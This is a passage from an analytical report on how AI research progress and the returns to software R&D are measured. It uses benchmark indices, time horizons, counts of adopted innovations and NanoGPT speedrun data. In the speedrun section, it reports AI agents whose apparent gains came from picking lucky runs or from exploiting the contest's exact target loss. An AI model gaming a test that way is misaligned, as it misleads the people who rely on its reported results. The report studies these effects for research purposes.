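Time horizons have a similar problem despite their true zero. Going from one hour to two is one doubling, and so is going from ten hours to twenty, but the second step adds ten times as many hours. Hours measure the length of human work exactly, but they don't show whether each doubling is an equal gain in capability. If people take exponentially longer as tasks get steadily harder, an exponential rise in horizons could reflect a steady rise in ability.

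Arguably, an index need only predict something of interest. Cunningham and colleagues note that the ECI has risen in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute over many orders of magnitude, so one point corresponds to about 17% more effective compute, whatever capability "really" is. The indices also help to predict each other. Todd used the correlation between time horizons and Anthropic's index to infer a horizon of around 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released to selected organisations in spring 2026. But he suspects that both measures rely heavily on coding tasks, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

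The reply works well when an analyst uses the index only to infer effective compute. Squaring the scores would also change the curve that relates scores to compute, so the estimate of effective compute would stay the same. This requires a reliable curve for models that differ only in compute, which does not exist for the newest models and their post-training. The reply gives much weaker support to a claim that capability itself has accelerated, because that claim depends on the spacing of the scale unless something else of interest, such as the speed of research, has accelerated too.

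### Saturation, targeted training and delay

Even a well-constructed scale becomes less precise as models approach its top. METR's set has 96 tasks that take longer than about a minute and whose lengths come from timed human attempts. Three quarters of these are shorter than 1.3 hours, and 90% are shorter than 5.5 hours. That leaves only about ten timed tasks to determine whether a model's horizon is, say, 8 hours or 16, so a few lucky successes can change the estimate. Todd gives 30 hours as the length of the longest task in the set, so an estimated horizon of 40 hours is an extrapolation.

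*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), a November update on METR's tests of public models, concludes that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. When a benchmark saturates, its score barely moves even as progress continues, so it understates research output. Adding harder tests makes further progress measurable again, but the scale then depends more on how the new tests are connected to the old ones.

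Training towards benchmarks has the opposite effect. A developer can buy or write practice problems that resemble a well-known test, which will raise the score more than the model's general ability. If the problems resemble the test more closely every year, the analyst will overestimate the growth of output and therefore r. A developer's internal tests are harder for other companies to train on, but the developer can still design its training around them. Todd prefers revenue as a check because it is the hardest figure to game, although revenue also depends on prices, marketing and competition between labs.

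Benchmark scores also appear later than the research behind them. A method found in January may enter a training run in April and reach the public in the autumn. Whitfill and colleagues model this process as instantaneous, though they acknowledge that training alone takes time. A constant delay doesn't matter while research input and output both grow steadily, because it shifts the output curve without changing its slope. But it distorts estimates of r when growth changes. If a lab doubles the growth rate of its research input and the results take nine months to appear, r will seem to have halved in the meantime.

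Releases are also irregular, so a single model can look like an acceleration. On Anthropic's index, Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months. Todd listed several possible causes, including chance, an unusually large training run, new general skills in long tasks, and researchers working faster with AI. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times larger. Using five times the compute would by itself add about 10 points to the ECI. Todd thought chance and the larger run were the most plausible explanations.

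### METR's assessment of Anthropic

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of Anthropic by a small METR team between August and October. The team examined data that outsiders lack: internal results for released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff, and surveys of employees. It also interviewed about 15 people.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The output variable is a benchmark index, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which METR measured a 1.9-fold rise in the speed of progress (EconoTimes, *METR Finds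 Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

The figure depends on the analysis. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of handling the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included models from other labs. The lower figure with other labs included would make sense if Anthropic had been behind its competitors and some of its recent progress was catching up. Todd had raised this possibility about Mythos.

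METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If so, research has sped up more than the index, because compute's contribution has not sped up. Suppose software accounted for 0.46 of progress before the acceleration and compute for 0.54. If total progress is now 1.9 times as fast and compute still contributes 0.54, software must contribute 1.36, almost three times as much as before. The table shows the same calculation for METR's other estimates.

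| Speed-up in the index | Implied speed-up in algorithmic progress |
|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1.2× |
| 1.4× | 1.9× |
| 1.9× | 3.0× |
| 2.9× | 5.1× |

The 0.46 comes from time horizons across several labs, so the right-hand column applies only roughly to Anthropic. The column also relies on the assumption that equal steps on the index represent equal gains in effective compute. If Anthropic's newer internal tests separate models more sharply than its older ones did, part of the 1.9 comes from the change in tests.

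As in other estimates by subtraction, the index's "algorithmic progress" includes gains from everything except training compute, even from practice problems that resemble the tests and longer reasoning before an answer. The index also can't measure how much models have improved at work without clear right answers, because most of the evidence comes from tasks that have them.

Benchmark gains also cannot identify who or what did the research. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks that other factors mattered more in late 2025. This estimate draws on staffing data, surveys and interviews as well as benchmark scores. It implies a much larger effect than Todd judged likely in the spring. He thought a 1.6-fold rise in researchers' productivity was plausible, but that it would speed up overall progress by only about 1.2 times.

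Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so METR's own conclusions are uncertain too. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

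The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency could triple without any rise in the return to research, r. If AI systems supplied most of the extra effort, research input also grew faster, and if its growth rate tripled too, r would be unchanged. To tell whether r has risen, an analyst would need to know how quickly AI labour inside Anthropic has grown, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much inference compute any lab devotes to research.

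## What does counting adopted innovations capture?

An adopted innovation is a change in method that a developer keeps in its training recipe, which is the network design, code, data choices and settings it uses to train its models. Each innovation has an author, a date and often a measured effect, so a list of them can show which improvements raised a lab's benchmark scores and who found them, which a benchmark index can't.

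### Activity and output

Most AI research ideas never become part of the recipe used to train a model. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use AI agents, describes much of AI research as a labour-intensive effort to build an improvement into one of the company's core models. Researchers design the improvement, write tests to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale and catch bugs. If it works, they add it to a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

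Each step produces something countable, but only adopted changes are the output that the production function describes. Experiments use compute and labour whether or not the lab learns anything from them, so their number is closer to a measure of research input. Ideas, finished tasks and merged code (code that a team has accepted into its shared codebase) fall between input and output. They result from earlier effort, but they raise algorithmic efficiency only if they lead to a change that the lab keeps.

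Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in April 2026 the company's model Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing Claude estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful and would add more than 800 to a count of merged changes, but they would probably add nothing to a count of better training methods.

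OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November sequel to the September report, lists lines of code changed and research experiments as outputs, alongside the company's version of the ECI. Code changes and experiments are products of a researcher's daily work, but counting them doesn't measure how much methods improved. Patent totals have the same weakness, and Schmookler came to treat them as an index of inventive activity.

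### Why the count follows the logarithm of efficiency

Suppose every adopted innovation multiplies algorithmic efficiency by the same factor, 1 + s. After n innovations, efficiency has risen from A₀ to

A = A₀ × (1 + s)^n

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

n = ln(A / A₀) / ln(1 + s)

The count is therefore proportional to the logarithm of efficiency. If each innovation raises efficiency by 2%, an eightfold improvement takes ln 8 / ln 1.02, or about 105 innovations. An eightfold improvement is three doublings, so each doubling takes about 35 innovations.

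If each innovation raises efficiency by 2%, a lab that adopts 35 a year doubles its efficiency every year. To recover A for the Jones law, an analyst has to raise 1.02 to the power of the cumulative count. Using the count in place of A would make this exponential growth look like a slowdown, because the count (35, 70, 105) grows by a smaller percentage each year.

Real innovations differ in size. The formula then becomes

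ln(A / A₀) = n × (average of ln(1 + s))

The count still tracks the logarithm of efficiency as long as the average gain stays the same. If the average gain falls from 2% to 1%, 35 innovations a year raise efficiency by only 42% instead of doubling it, but the count doesn't change. This is a serious problem for estimating idea difficulty. If the same research effort produces as many improvements as before but each is smaller, ideas have become harder to find, and an analyst who relies on the count will miss it.

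A count is also a poor summary when a few changes matter far more than the rest. The move from LSTMs to transformers may account for most of a decade's savings in compute, yet it would count as one innovation, the same as a slightly better learning-rate schedule.

Overlapping gains cause a different error. Suppose chips spend 20% of each training step waiting for data, and two changes can each eliminate the wait. Either one makes training 1.25 times as fast. Multiplying the two speedups gives 1.56, but a lab that adopts both still trains only 1.25 times as fast.

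The lab can avoid this error by measuring each change as an addition to the current recipe. The factors then multiply to the correct total, but the credit depends on the order of adoption. The change added first gets the full 1.25, and the other has no measurable effect, so it probably is never counted.

### Seventy-seven speedrun records

The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model to a fixed loss in the least time, has an unusually complete public list of adopted changes. *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (METR, 2026) covers the 77 records that 36 contributors had set by March 2026, which together made training 31 times as fast. A METR researcher, helped by an AI coding tool, reviewed the code and discussion behind each record and classified the records by depth and origin.

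Depth describes how non-obvious the idea was. A shallow change might be an upgrade to a newer version of PyTorch, a neural network library. A moderate change, such as changing the amount of text per training step in three phases, takes expertise. Deep changes are novel ideas or unexpected transfers from another field. A breakthrough is new research that others widely adopt, and METR's example is Muon, the parameter-update rule.

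Shallow and moderate changes together produced a speedup of about 21 times. Speedups multiply, so deep changes and breakthroughs contributed a further factor of only about 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, the less original work contributed almost 90% of the improvement.

The classification by origin gives a similar picture. The shares in the last column are logarithmic and rounded to the nearest 5%.

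| Origin | Meaning | Combined speedup | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | Contributor applied a technique directly from a paper or library | 6.7× | 55% |
| Adapted | Contributor substantially modified existing work | 3.0× | 30% |
| Invented | Core idea came from the speedrun | 1.6× | 15% |

Only one of the first 20 records, Muon, was an invention, while 33% of the later records were. In total, about 20 records, or a quarter, were inventions, so a simple count would overstate inventions' share of the speedup.

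The gains also shrank sharply over time. According to METR's July study of the speedrun, the records from the nineteenth onwards cut training time by 57%, a factor of about 2.3, and none of them contributed more than 8%. The first 18 must therefore account for a factor of about 14 in the 33-fold total. They had an average gain of around 16%, compared with around 1.3% for the later records. The first 18 make up 22% of the 82 records but about three quarters of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

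METR found that the average proportional gain per record stayed steady within the later period, so the number of records would have been a fair measure of progress over those roughly 15 months. But an analyst would have needed the training times to check this, and with those available, there is little reason to use the count as the measure of output.

The list remains useful for studying who makes progress and how. The top 10 of the 38 contributors produced 90% of the total speedup. The two contributors METR interviewed set 30% of the records but produced only 12% of the speedup.

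### The research behind an imported change

METR also calculated from its language model's estimates of hours that an imported change took about two hours of work per 1% speedup, and an invented one about eight times as much.

The eightfold gap is less certain than it looks. METR told the language model that invented techniques require more exploration than imported ones, which may be partly why the model assigned them more hours. Imported changes also tended to produce larger speedups, so they would take fewer hours per 1% speedup even if the total hours were the same.

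The eightfold gap doesn't appear in the hours contributors recalled spending on six records. The three that drew on outside papers took 61 hours for a combined 3.6% speedup, or about 17 hours per 1%. The other three took 81 hours for 6.2%, or about 13 hours per 1%. Six records are too few to settle the matter, but all six came after the early period of large, easy gains. Part of the gap may therefore reflect when most imports happened rather than how hard it is to import an idea.

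An innovation that takes little effort to adopt can depend on a great deal of research. The twelfth speedrun record used FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool for running attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to others in the text. Training became 30% faster, although the contributor had mainly moved existing code over to the new tool. PyTorch's developers had done the difficult work, but the speedrun's research input doesn't include their hours.

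An analyst can deal with this by counting every adopted change and including outside research in R, but outside research is very hard to measure. The alternative is to count only inventions, which matches the output more closely to the contributors' own effort but reduces the speedup under study from 31-fold to 1.6-fold. Even inventions may build on earlier research. One late record combined a 2017 idea about storing word information with recent work by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

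A frontier lab that reads published papers faces the same choice. If several labs published their counts, adding them together would count some inventions more than once. For example, the developers of two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, also adopted Muon, so a combined count would include it three times, once for the speedrun and once for each model.

### What counts as adopted?

Any count depends on who decides which changes to keep and by what standard. METR's July study tested this with AI agents. It started six models from record 78, when training took about 86 seconds, and let each run spend up to $10,000 on model use and experiments over five days.

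When METR re-ran the final versions produced by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, it found no improvement over the starting point. The agents' apparent progress had come from selecting lucky runs. The two best agents, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, achieved real speedups of about 1.5% and 1%. METR considers this equivalent to one or two human contributions.

METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the five main changes from each of these two agents. The maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas mergeable, meaning good enough to accept into the shared code. The mergeable ideas accounted for a smaller share of the speedup, roughly 60% for Opus 4.8 and 50% for GPT-5.5.

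Two of the three rejected changes produced some of the larger gains, around 0.5% each, by exploiting the contest's exact target loss. Opus 4.8 extended training past its planned schedule until the model reached the target. GPT-5.5 stopped updating part of the network once the loss came within about 0.001 of it. The maintainer thought some of the underlying techniques were reasonable but that these versions were too brittle. The third rejected change fixed a memory problem and had no effect on speed.

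The maintainer called three of the seven mergeable changes good optimizations and the other four less general. One of the three was GPT-5.5's redesign of the code that loads training data, which the model arrived at by studying how long each training step took. The maintainer described the agents' work overall as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

The same agents' work can therefore yield very different counts:

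| Standard | Innovations counted |
|---|---|
| Every main change | 10 |
| Changes with an apparent effect on speed | 9 |
| Changes the maintainer would merge | 7 |
| Changes the maintainer rated as good optimizations | 3 |

A count of ideas tried would be much larger still, since GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 variants of the code.

The choice of standard also affects comparisons between agents and people. METR calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human contributor would achieve the same improvement. It was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, but these figures include the speedup from changes the maintainer would reject. Excluding those changes would make the agents look weaker. Newer models may do better, and METR thinks its setup wasted money on experiments.

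Passing an automatic test is a weak standard in ordinary software too. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark measures how well AI agents fix real problems in open-source code. According to a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, maintainers would not merge about half of the agents' changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

A team's count of adopted innovations can also rise faster than efficiency does if the team starts accepting smaller improvements. METR thinks the bar for merging a speedrun change has probably fallen over the past year, as large gains have become harder to find. AI agents could make this worse because they can produce many small adjustments. A minimum size for each gain would help, but small gains take a lot of compute to verify. A 0.1% improvement saves less than a tenth of a second in an 86-second run, and METR re-ran each claimed improvement more than 40 times to separate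 real gains from noise.

Even the official records leave some doubt about who found a change. By April 2026, four of them credited an AI agent together with a human contributor. METR rated none of the four as deep, but they looked much like recent human records, and four are too few to show a difference. METR also didn't know how closely people had directed the agents or how many attempts had failed. One agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months, so changing that setting in the recipe would not have affected training during that time.

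### What laboratories publish

No AI laboratory has published a count of its adopted innovations over time. Cunningham and colleagues say that two of the biggest unknowns are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside labs and what share of technical advances AI systems produce, and they ask companies to release data on both. So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly published data on activity.

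OpenAI's November report estimates how often agents complete research tasks without human help. In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

These success rates on delegated work can rise when researchers delegate different tasks, even if the agents haven't improved. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An equal mix of the two would average 52%, while three monitoring tasks for every coding task would average about 66%. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed what they assign. Completing a monitoring task also doesn't usually change the training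 recipe.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day in October. This figure is a rough measure of AI labour, which is a research input. The report's interviews come closer to counting adopted innovations. OpenAI staff attributed a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra to people, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. The interviews don't include the total number of ideas or their effect on training compute.

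OpenAI also reported in September that experiments per active researcher had reached their highest level since its records began in January 2025. Its available compute had grown significantly over the same period, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that researchers had become more productive. The company warned that such figures are easy to collect but hard to interpret.

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat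 lower. METR's Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that researchers became more than twice as productive.

All of these estimates measure how much work people get done, not how much of that work led to better training methods. Weighting each code change by its difficulty doesn't solve this. Epoch AI weighted changes to OpenAI's public Codex repository by asking three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each merged change without AI tools. The result measures the human labour a change would have required, which may have little to do with its effect on training.

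Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three further measures: AI's share of research and development work, the oversight of AI agents, and the allocation of compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic measured AI's share by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and having Claude rate how far AI had automated each kind. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. This measure weights tasks by human working time, so a week of work counts the same whether the idea fails or leads to a breakthrough.

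Commercial secrecy is one likely reason labs don't publish lists of adopted changes. Anthropic told METR that its redactions to the October assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Describing each new training method would also accelerate them. But a lab could publish the number of adopted changes and their combined effect on training compute without describing any of them. It could give separate figures for changes found by people and changes found by AI systems.

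## How much do the fitted returns and elasticities change with the output measure?

Two analysts can fit the Jones law to the same research effort and AI improvements but report different returns because they record the improvements in different units. Sometimes a simple rule converts one result into the other. But taking a logarithm or using a percentage score changes the shape of the relationship between effort and output, so no single factor can convert the results.

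### Raising the output to a power

The Jones law in its divided form is

(dA/dt)/A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

Suppose an analyst uses B = A^k as the output variable, where k is a positive constant. B then grows k times as fast as A, and A equals B^(1/k). Substituting both into the law gives

(dB/dt)/B = kδ R^λ B^(−β/k)

Changing the output from A to A^k leaves the form of the equation the same, so the analyst can fit it in the same way. λ does not change, β becomes β/k, and r, which is λ/β, becomes k × r. For example, if λ and β are both 0.5 with A as the output, r is 1. With A² as the output, λ is still 0.5, β is 0.25, and r is 2. Idea difficulty, β, halves because the same slowdown is spread over twice as many doublings of output.

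Nothing in the data favours one value of k over another. Erdil and colleagues solve the Jones law and show that the increase in A^β between two dates is proportional to the sum of R^λ over that period. Since B^(β/k) equals A^β, both analysts fit the same curve and make the same forecasts.

Erdil and colleagues' most detailed data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Each new version has an Elo rating, the standard score for playing strength. The researchers converted ratings into efficiency using a published relation between extra computing time and rating points. Under that relation, a gain of E points multiplies efficiency by e^(E/143), so a gain of about 99 points doubles it. They measured research input by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. The fit gives λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and r = 0.83.

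An analyst could also convert Elo ratings into odds, which grow exponentially with the rating, and use the odds as the output variable. By definition, a 400-point rating lead means that a player should score ten times as many points as the opponent. The odds equal efficiency to the power 0.82, so λ would still be 0.39, but β would be 0.58 and r would be 0.68.

Changing the output measure changes the uncertainty interval as well as the estimate of r. For chess, the 95% interval around 0.83 runs from about 0.53 to 1.12, so r could be above or below one. With efficiency squared as the output, the same data would give an r of 1.65 and an interval from 1.06 to 2.24, entirely above one.

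A similar rule applies to research input. Replacing R with R^j divides both λ and r by j, so using a measure of effort that grows half as fast as R in percentage terms doubles both.

### Logarithms and percentage scores

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by about 6.5 points for each e-fold (2.7-fold) increase in effective compute. With training compute fixed, it therefore follows the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency. Writing I for the index, its growth rate under the Jones law is

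(dI/dt)/I = 6.5 δ R^λ A^(−β) / I

A is an exponential function of I, so the right-hand side isn't a power of I, and no constant exponent describes how progress slows. One can still calculate the exponent at a particular score. With constant effort, a 1% rise in I lowers the growth rate of I by about

(1 + β × I / 6.5)%

With β = 1 and a score of 140, the apparent idea difficulty is 22.5. If λ is also 1, the apparent r is 0.04, compared with 1 when efficiency is the output measure.

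The index's zero point is arbitrary. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the same model would score 40, the apparent idea difficulty would be 7.2 and the apparent r would be 0.14. Both results depend more on where the zero is set than on how hard new ideas are to find.

A percentage score adds diminishing returns of its own. If A is the odds of a correct answer, as in Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, the growth rate of accuracy P is

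(dP/dt)/P = (1 − P) × (dA/dt)/A

As P approaches one, accuracy almost stops growing even if the odds keep doubling. Suppose each eightfold rise in cumulative research input raises the odds eightfold, so r is always 1 when the odds are the output. Starting from even odds, accuracy rises from 50% to 88.9%, then to 98.5% and 99.8%. With accuracy as the output, r is 0.28 for the first step, 0.05 for the second and 0.007 for the third.

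A real limit on software would also make r fall. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models such a limit, on the grounds that no algorithm running on a basic calculator will ever match a top expert. In this model, r falls by a constant amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, a tenfold improvement lowers r by a tenth of its current value, whereas in the accuracy example an eightfold improvement lowered it by more than 80%. Switching to log-odds or a harder test would remove the fall in the accuracy example, but not one caused by a real limit.

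### One history in several units

Suppose cumulative research input and algorithmic efficiency both rise eightfold while training compute stays the same. Both have doubled three times, so r is 1 when efficiency is the output. The table shows r for the same history with other output variables. In each row, r is the logarithm of the factor by which output rises, divided by the logarithm of 8. The figures are illustrative calculations, not published estimates.

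| Output variable | Before | After | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Time horizon, with an elasticity of 0.45 | 1 hour | 2.5 hours | 0.45 |
| Number of adopted innovations, each a 2% gain | 100 | 205 | 0.35 |
| Inverse of reducible loss, with α = 0.15 | 1 | 1.37 | 0.15 |
| ECI | 140 | 153.5 | 0.04 |
| e raised to the power of the ECI | 1 | about 740,000 | 6.5 |

The ECI and its exponential contain the same information, but their returns differ by a factor of almost 150. The exponential's return equals the ECI's slope of 6.5 points per e-fold, because the exponential is efficiency to the power 6.5.

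Time horizon, inverse reducible loss and the exponential of the ECI are all powers of efficiency, so dividing each measure's return by its exponent gives 1 again. The raw index and the innovation count have no such exponent because their returns depend on the starting value. If the lab had started with 1,000 adopted innovations instead of 100, the same 105 additions would give an r of 0.05.

Using total loss instead of reducible loss would lower the return further. With a floor of 1.70 and an initial loss of 2.10, the eightfold gain in efficiency lowers the loss to 1.99. Because most of the loss is irreducible, the inverse of total loss rises by only 5%, which gives an r of 0.025.

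These calculations hold training compute fixed, but real training compute has been growing. If it also rose eightfold, effective compute would rise 64-fold. An analyst who didn't subtract the contribution of compute would then estimate an r of 0.9 from time horizon, 0.3 from inverse reducible loss and 13 from the exponential of the ECI. The estimate from efficiency would stay at 1.

### The same inputs with different efficiency estimates

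Measuring output as algorithmic efficiency fixes the unit, but analysts still have to choose among published estimates of how fast efficiency is growing. Tadepalli estimates that research input grows by 0.86 log points a year (0.69 log points is one doubling), based on staff numbers at leading AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. The table keeps that figure fixed and changes only the efficiency estimate. The returns are again illustrative arithmetic.

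| Efficiency estimate | Growth in log points a year | r |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model innovations whose savings don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Training compute for a given accuracy on ImageNet | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Pretraining compute for a given loss on text | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Inference compute for a given score on graduate-level science questions | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Tenfold a year for the whole stack, including post-training | 2.30 | 2.7 |

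The highest return is more than 25 times the lowest, although the research effort is the same in every row. Among the three middle estimates, the highest is only 27% above the lowest. The 0.09 estimate leaves out the move from LSTMs to transformers. The tenfold figure has an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year, which alone would put r anywhere from 0.8 to 4.5.

Another figure of ten times a year is easy to confuse with this one. Forethought uses it for the growth of effective compute, which includes growth in physical compute, and attributes half of overall AI progress to software. Half of a tenfold rise is 1.15 log points, which would give an r of about 1.3 instead of 2.7.

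Tadepalli averages four of the estimates in the table, leaving out the tenfold figure. The inference estimate gets half of the weight because it is closest to what the model needs, and the other three get a sixth each. The weighted average is 0.92, which gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli avoids pooling in logarithms because that method would also weight the estimates by their precision, and the 0.09 estimate has no published interval. The choice is reasonable, but a geometric average with the same weights would be 0.71, for an r of 0.83, so the central estimate of r could easily have fallen below one.

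Tadepalli also estimates a return for capability, using the same growth in research input. METR's time horizons have grown by 1.93 log points a year since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of this, or 0.89 log points a year, to software. Dividing by the growth in research input, 0.86, gives an r of 1.03 with time horizon as the output.

Tadepalli then estimates how quickly longer horizons reduce the share of research work that only people can do. In a fit to the lengths of METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. In log terms, the human-only share shrinks 1.31 times as fast as the horizon grows, so r for this output is 1.35.

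The last step converts the human-only share into the most research a lab could do with unlimited AI labour for the automated tasks. Because the research tasks complement one another, automating a little more of the human work raises this maximum a lot, and r becomes 3.45, which Tadepalli reports as the return to capability.

The returns of 1.03, 1.35 and 3.45 are based on the same horizon data and research input. They differ because of the conversions, which are uncertain. The factor of 1.31 is fitted to 15 tasks longer than four hours. If the fit includes all tasks longer than one hour, the factor is 0.52 and the final return falls from 3.45 to about 1.4. Across Tadepalli's assumed range for how easily research tasks can replace one another, the final return would vary from 1.35 to about 8.

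### Published estimates of the return

The main published estimates vary less than these examples, mostly because they all use some kind of efficiency as the output measure. Tadepalli lists several, including two from Epoch AI in 2025 that use the number of published papers as the research input.

| Source | Output variable | Research input | r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program's efficiency | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 (95%) |
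| Erdil and colleagues | Training efficiency in computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 (90%) |
| Epoch AI, as listed by Tadepalli | Training efficiency in computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) |
| Epoch AI, as listed by Tadepalli | Training efficiency of language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 (90%) |
| Forethought | Software, in equivalent AI copies | Researchers | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 (judgement) |
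| Tadepalli | Inference and training efficiency, combined | Staff at AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) |

Only the interval for language models lies entirely above one. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives more weight to the chess estimate than to the others from the 2024 survey because the chess data are the most detailed. But chess is also the domain furthest from the work of an AI lab.

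Forethought's 1.2 looks close to the others, but it comes from a chain of adjustments, several of which change the output measure. In this model, software doubles when a lab can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips. An improvement in ability or speed counts as the number of extra copies that would be equally useful.

Forethought starts from an r of 1.4 for training efficiency in computer vision. Better training also makes models more capable, and Forethought estimates that a doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings in the number of copies, which raises r to 2.8. Adding gains from post-training brings it to 4. Forethought then lowers r to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer develop methods for ever-larger hardware. Finally, it lowers r to 1.2 to allow for software coming closer to its limits by 2030.

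Converting training efficiency to copies applies the rescaling rule with k = 2. Forethought has thin evidence for this value. Small machine learning experiments suggest a k of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. If the other adjustments stay in proportion, these values would put the final estimate at 1.0 and 1.5 respectively. Without either the conversion or the addition for post-training, the estimate would be about 0.4.

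The 1.2 is λ/β multiplied by the share of cognitive labour in research input, which Forethought sets at 0.5. Its central values for λ and β are 0.6 and 0.25, which alone would give 2.4. Forethought gets the interval from 0.4 to 3.6 by dividing and multiplying the central estimate by three, so it isn't a statistical interval like the one for chess.

### How much of the spread comes from research input?

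Differences in research input can affect estimated returns as much as differences in output. Erdil and colleagues also estimated returns for SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solvers' efficiency doubled only every two years, compared with every nine months for computer vision, yet their estimated r is 3.5, more than twice that of computer vision. This is because research input grew much more slowly for SAT solvers. The survey's simple estimates imply that the number of authors grew by about 0.08 log points a year for SAT solvers and 0.64 for computer vision.

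The two-year doubling time for SAT solvers is only a rough guess. It combines the usual doubling time for hardware with a finding that algorithms contributed at least as much progress as hardware. But even if efficiency had grown half as fast, r would still be above the estimate for computer vision.

For language models, r depends heavily on what counts as research input. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the AI sector grow by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 log points. Dividing the combined efficiency estimate of 0.92 by 0.21 would give an r of 4.4 instead of 1.07. If research input includes experimental compute as well as staff at leading companies, it grows by about 1.15 log points a year, and r is 0.80.

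Counting only leading companies' staff leaves out the published research those companies use, but counting the wider sector includes many people whose work never affects a frontier model, so neither measure is clearly right. Erdil and colleagues note that the difference is largest in new fields, where a narrow measure starts from a small base and can grow far faster than a broad one.

The gap between 1.89 for language models and Tadepalli's 1.07 also seems to come mostly from inputs. If efficiency grew by 0.99 log points a year in the language-model estimate, as Ho and colleagues found for pretraining, it grew only 8% faster than Tadepalli's 0.92. That difference explains about an eighth of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The rest comes from measuring inputs with papers instead of staff and from differences in the statistical method.

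The estimation method alone can change r by a factor of three. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year while the number of tests grew by 23%, so dividing the growth rates gives an r of 2.4. Erdil and colleagues' full fit to the same two series gives 0.83. Dividing growth rates recovers the true r only under steady growth. If effort stopped growing, for example, efficiency would still rise for a while, and the quotient would be infinite whatever the true r was.

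Tadepalli's 1.07 is also a ratio of two growth rates measured over different periods. Staff growth is mostly measured from late 2022, while the inference data run from April 2024 to November 2025. An error far smaller than the chess error could move this estimate below one.

Output is still a larger source of uncertainty than input in Tadepalli's simulations, which test whether the returns to efficiency and capability both exceed one. Knowing the exact growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about this result, while knowing the growth rate of research input would remove 11%. But the simulations let input growth vary only between 0.64 and 1.15, which excludes the sector-wide figure of 0.21. A wider range would increase the share of uncertainty that comes from inputs.

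### Estimating λ and β separately

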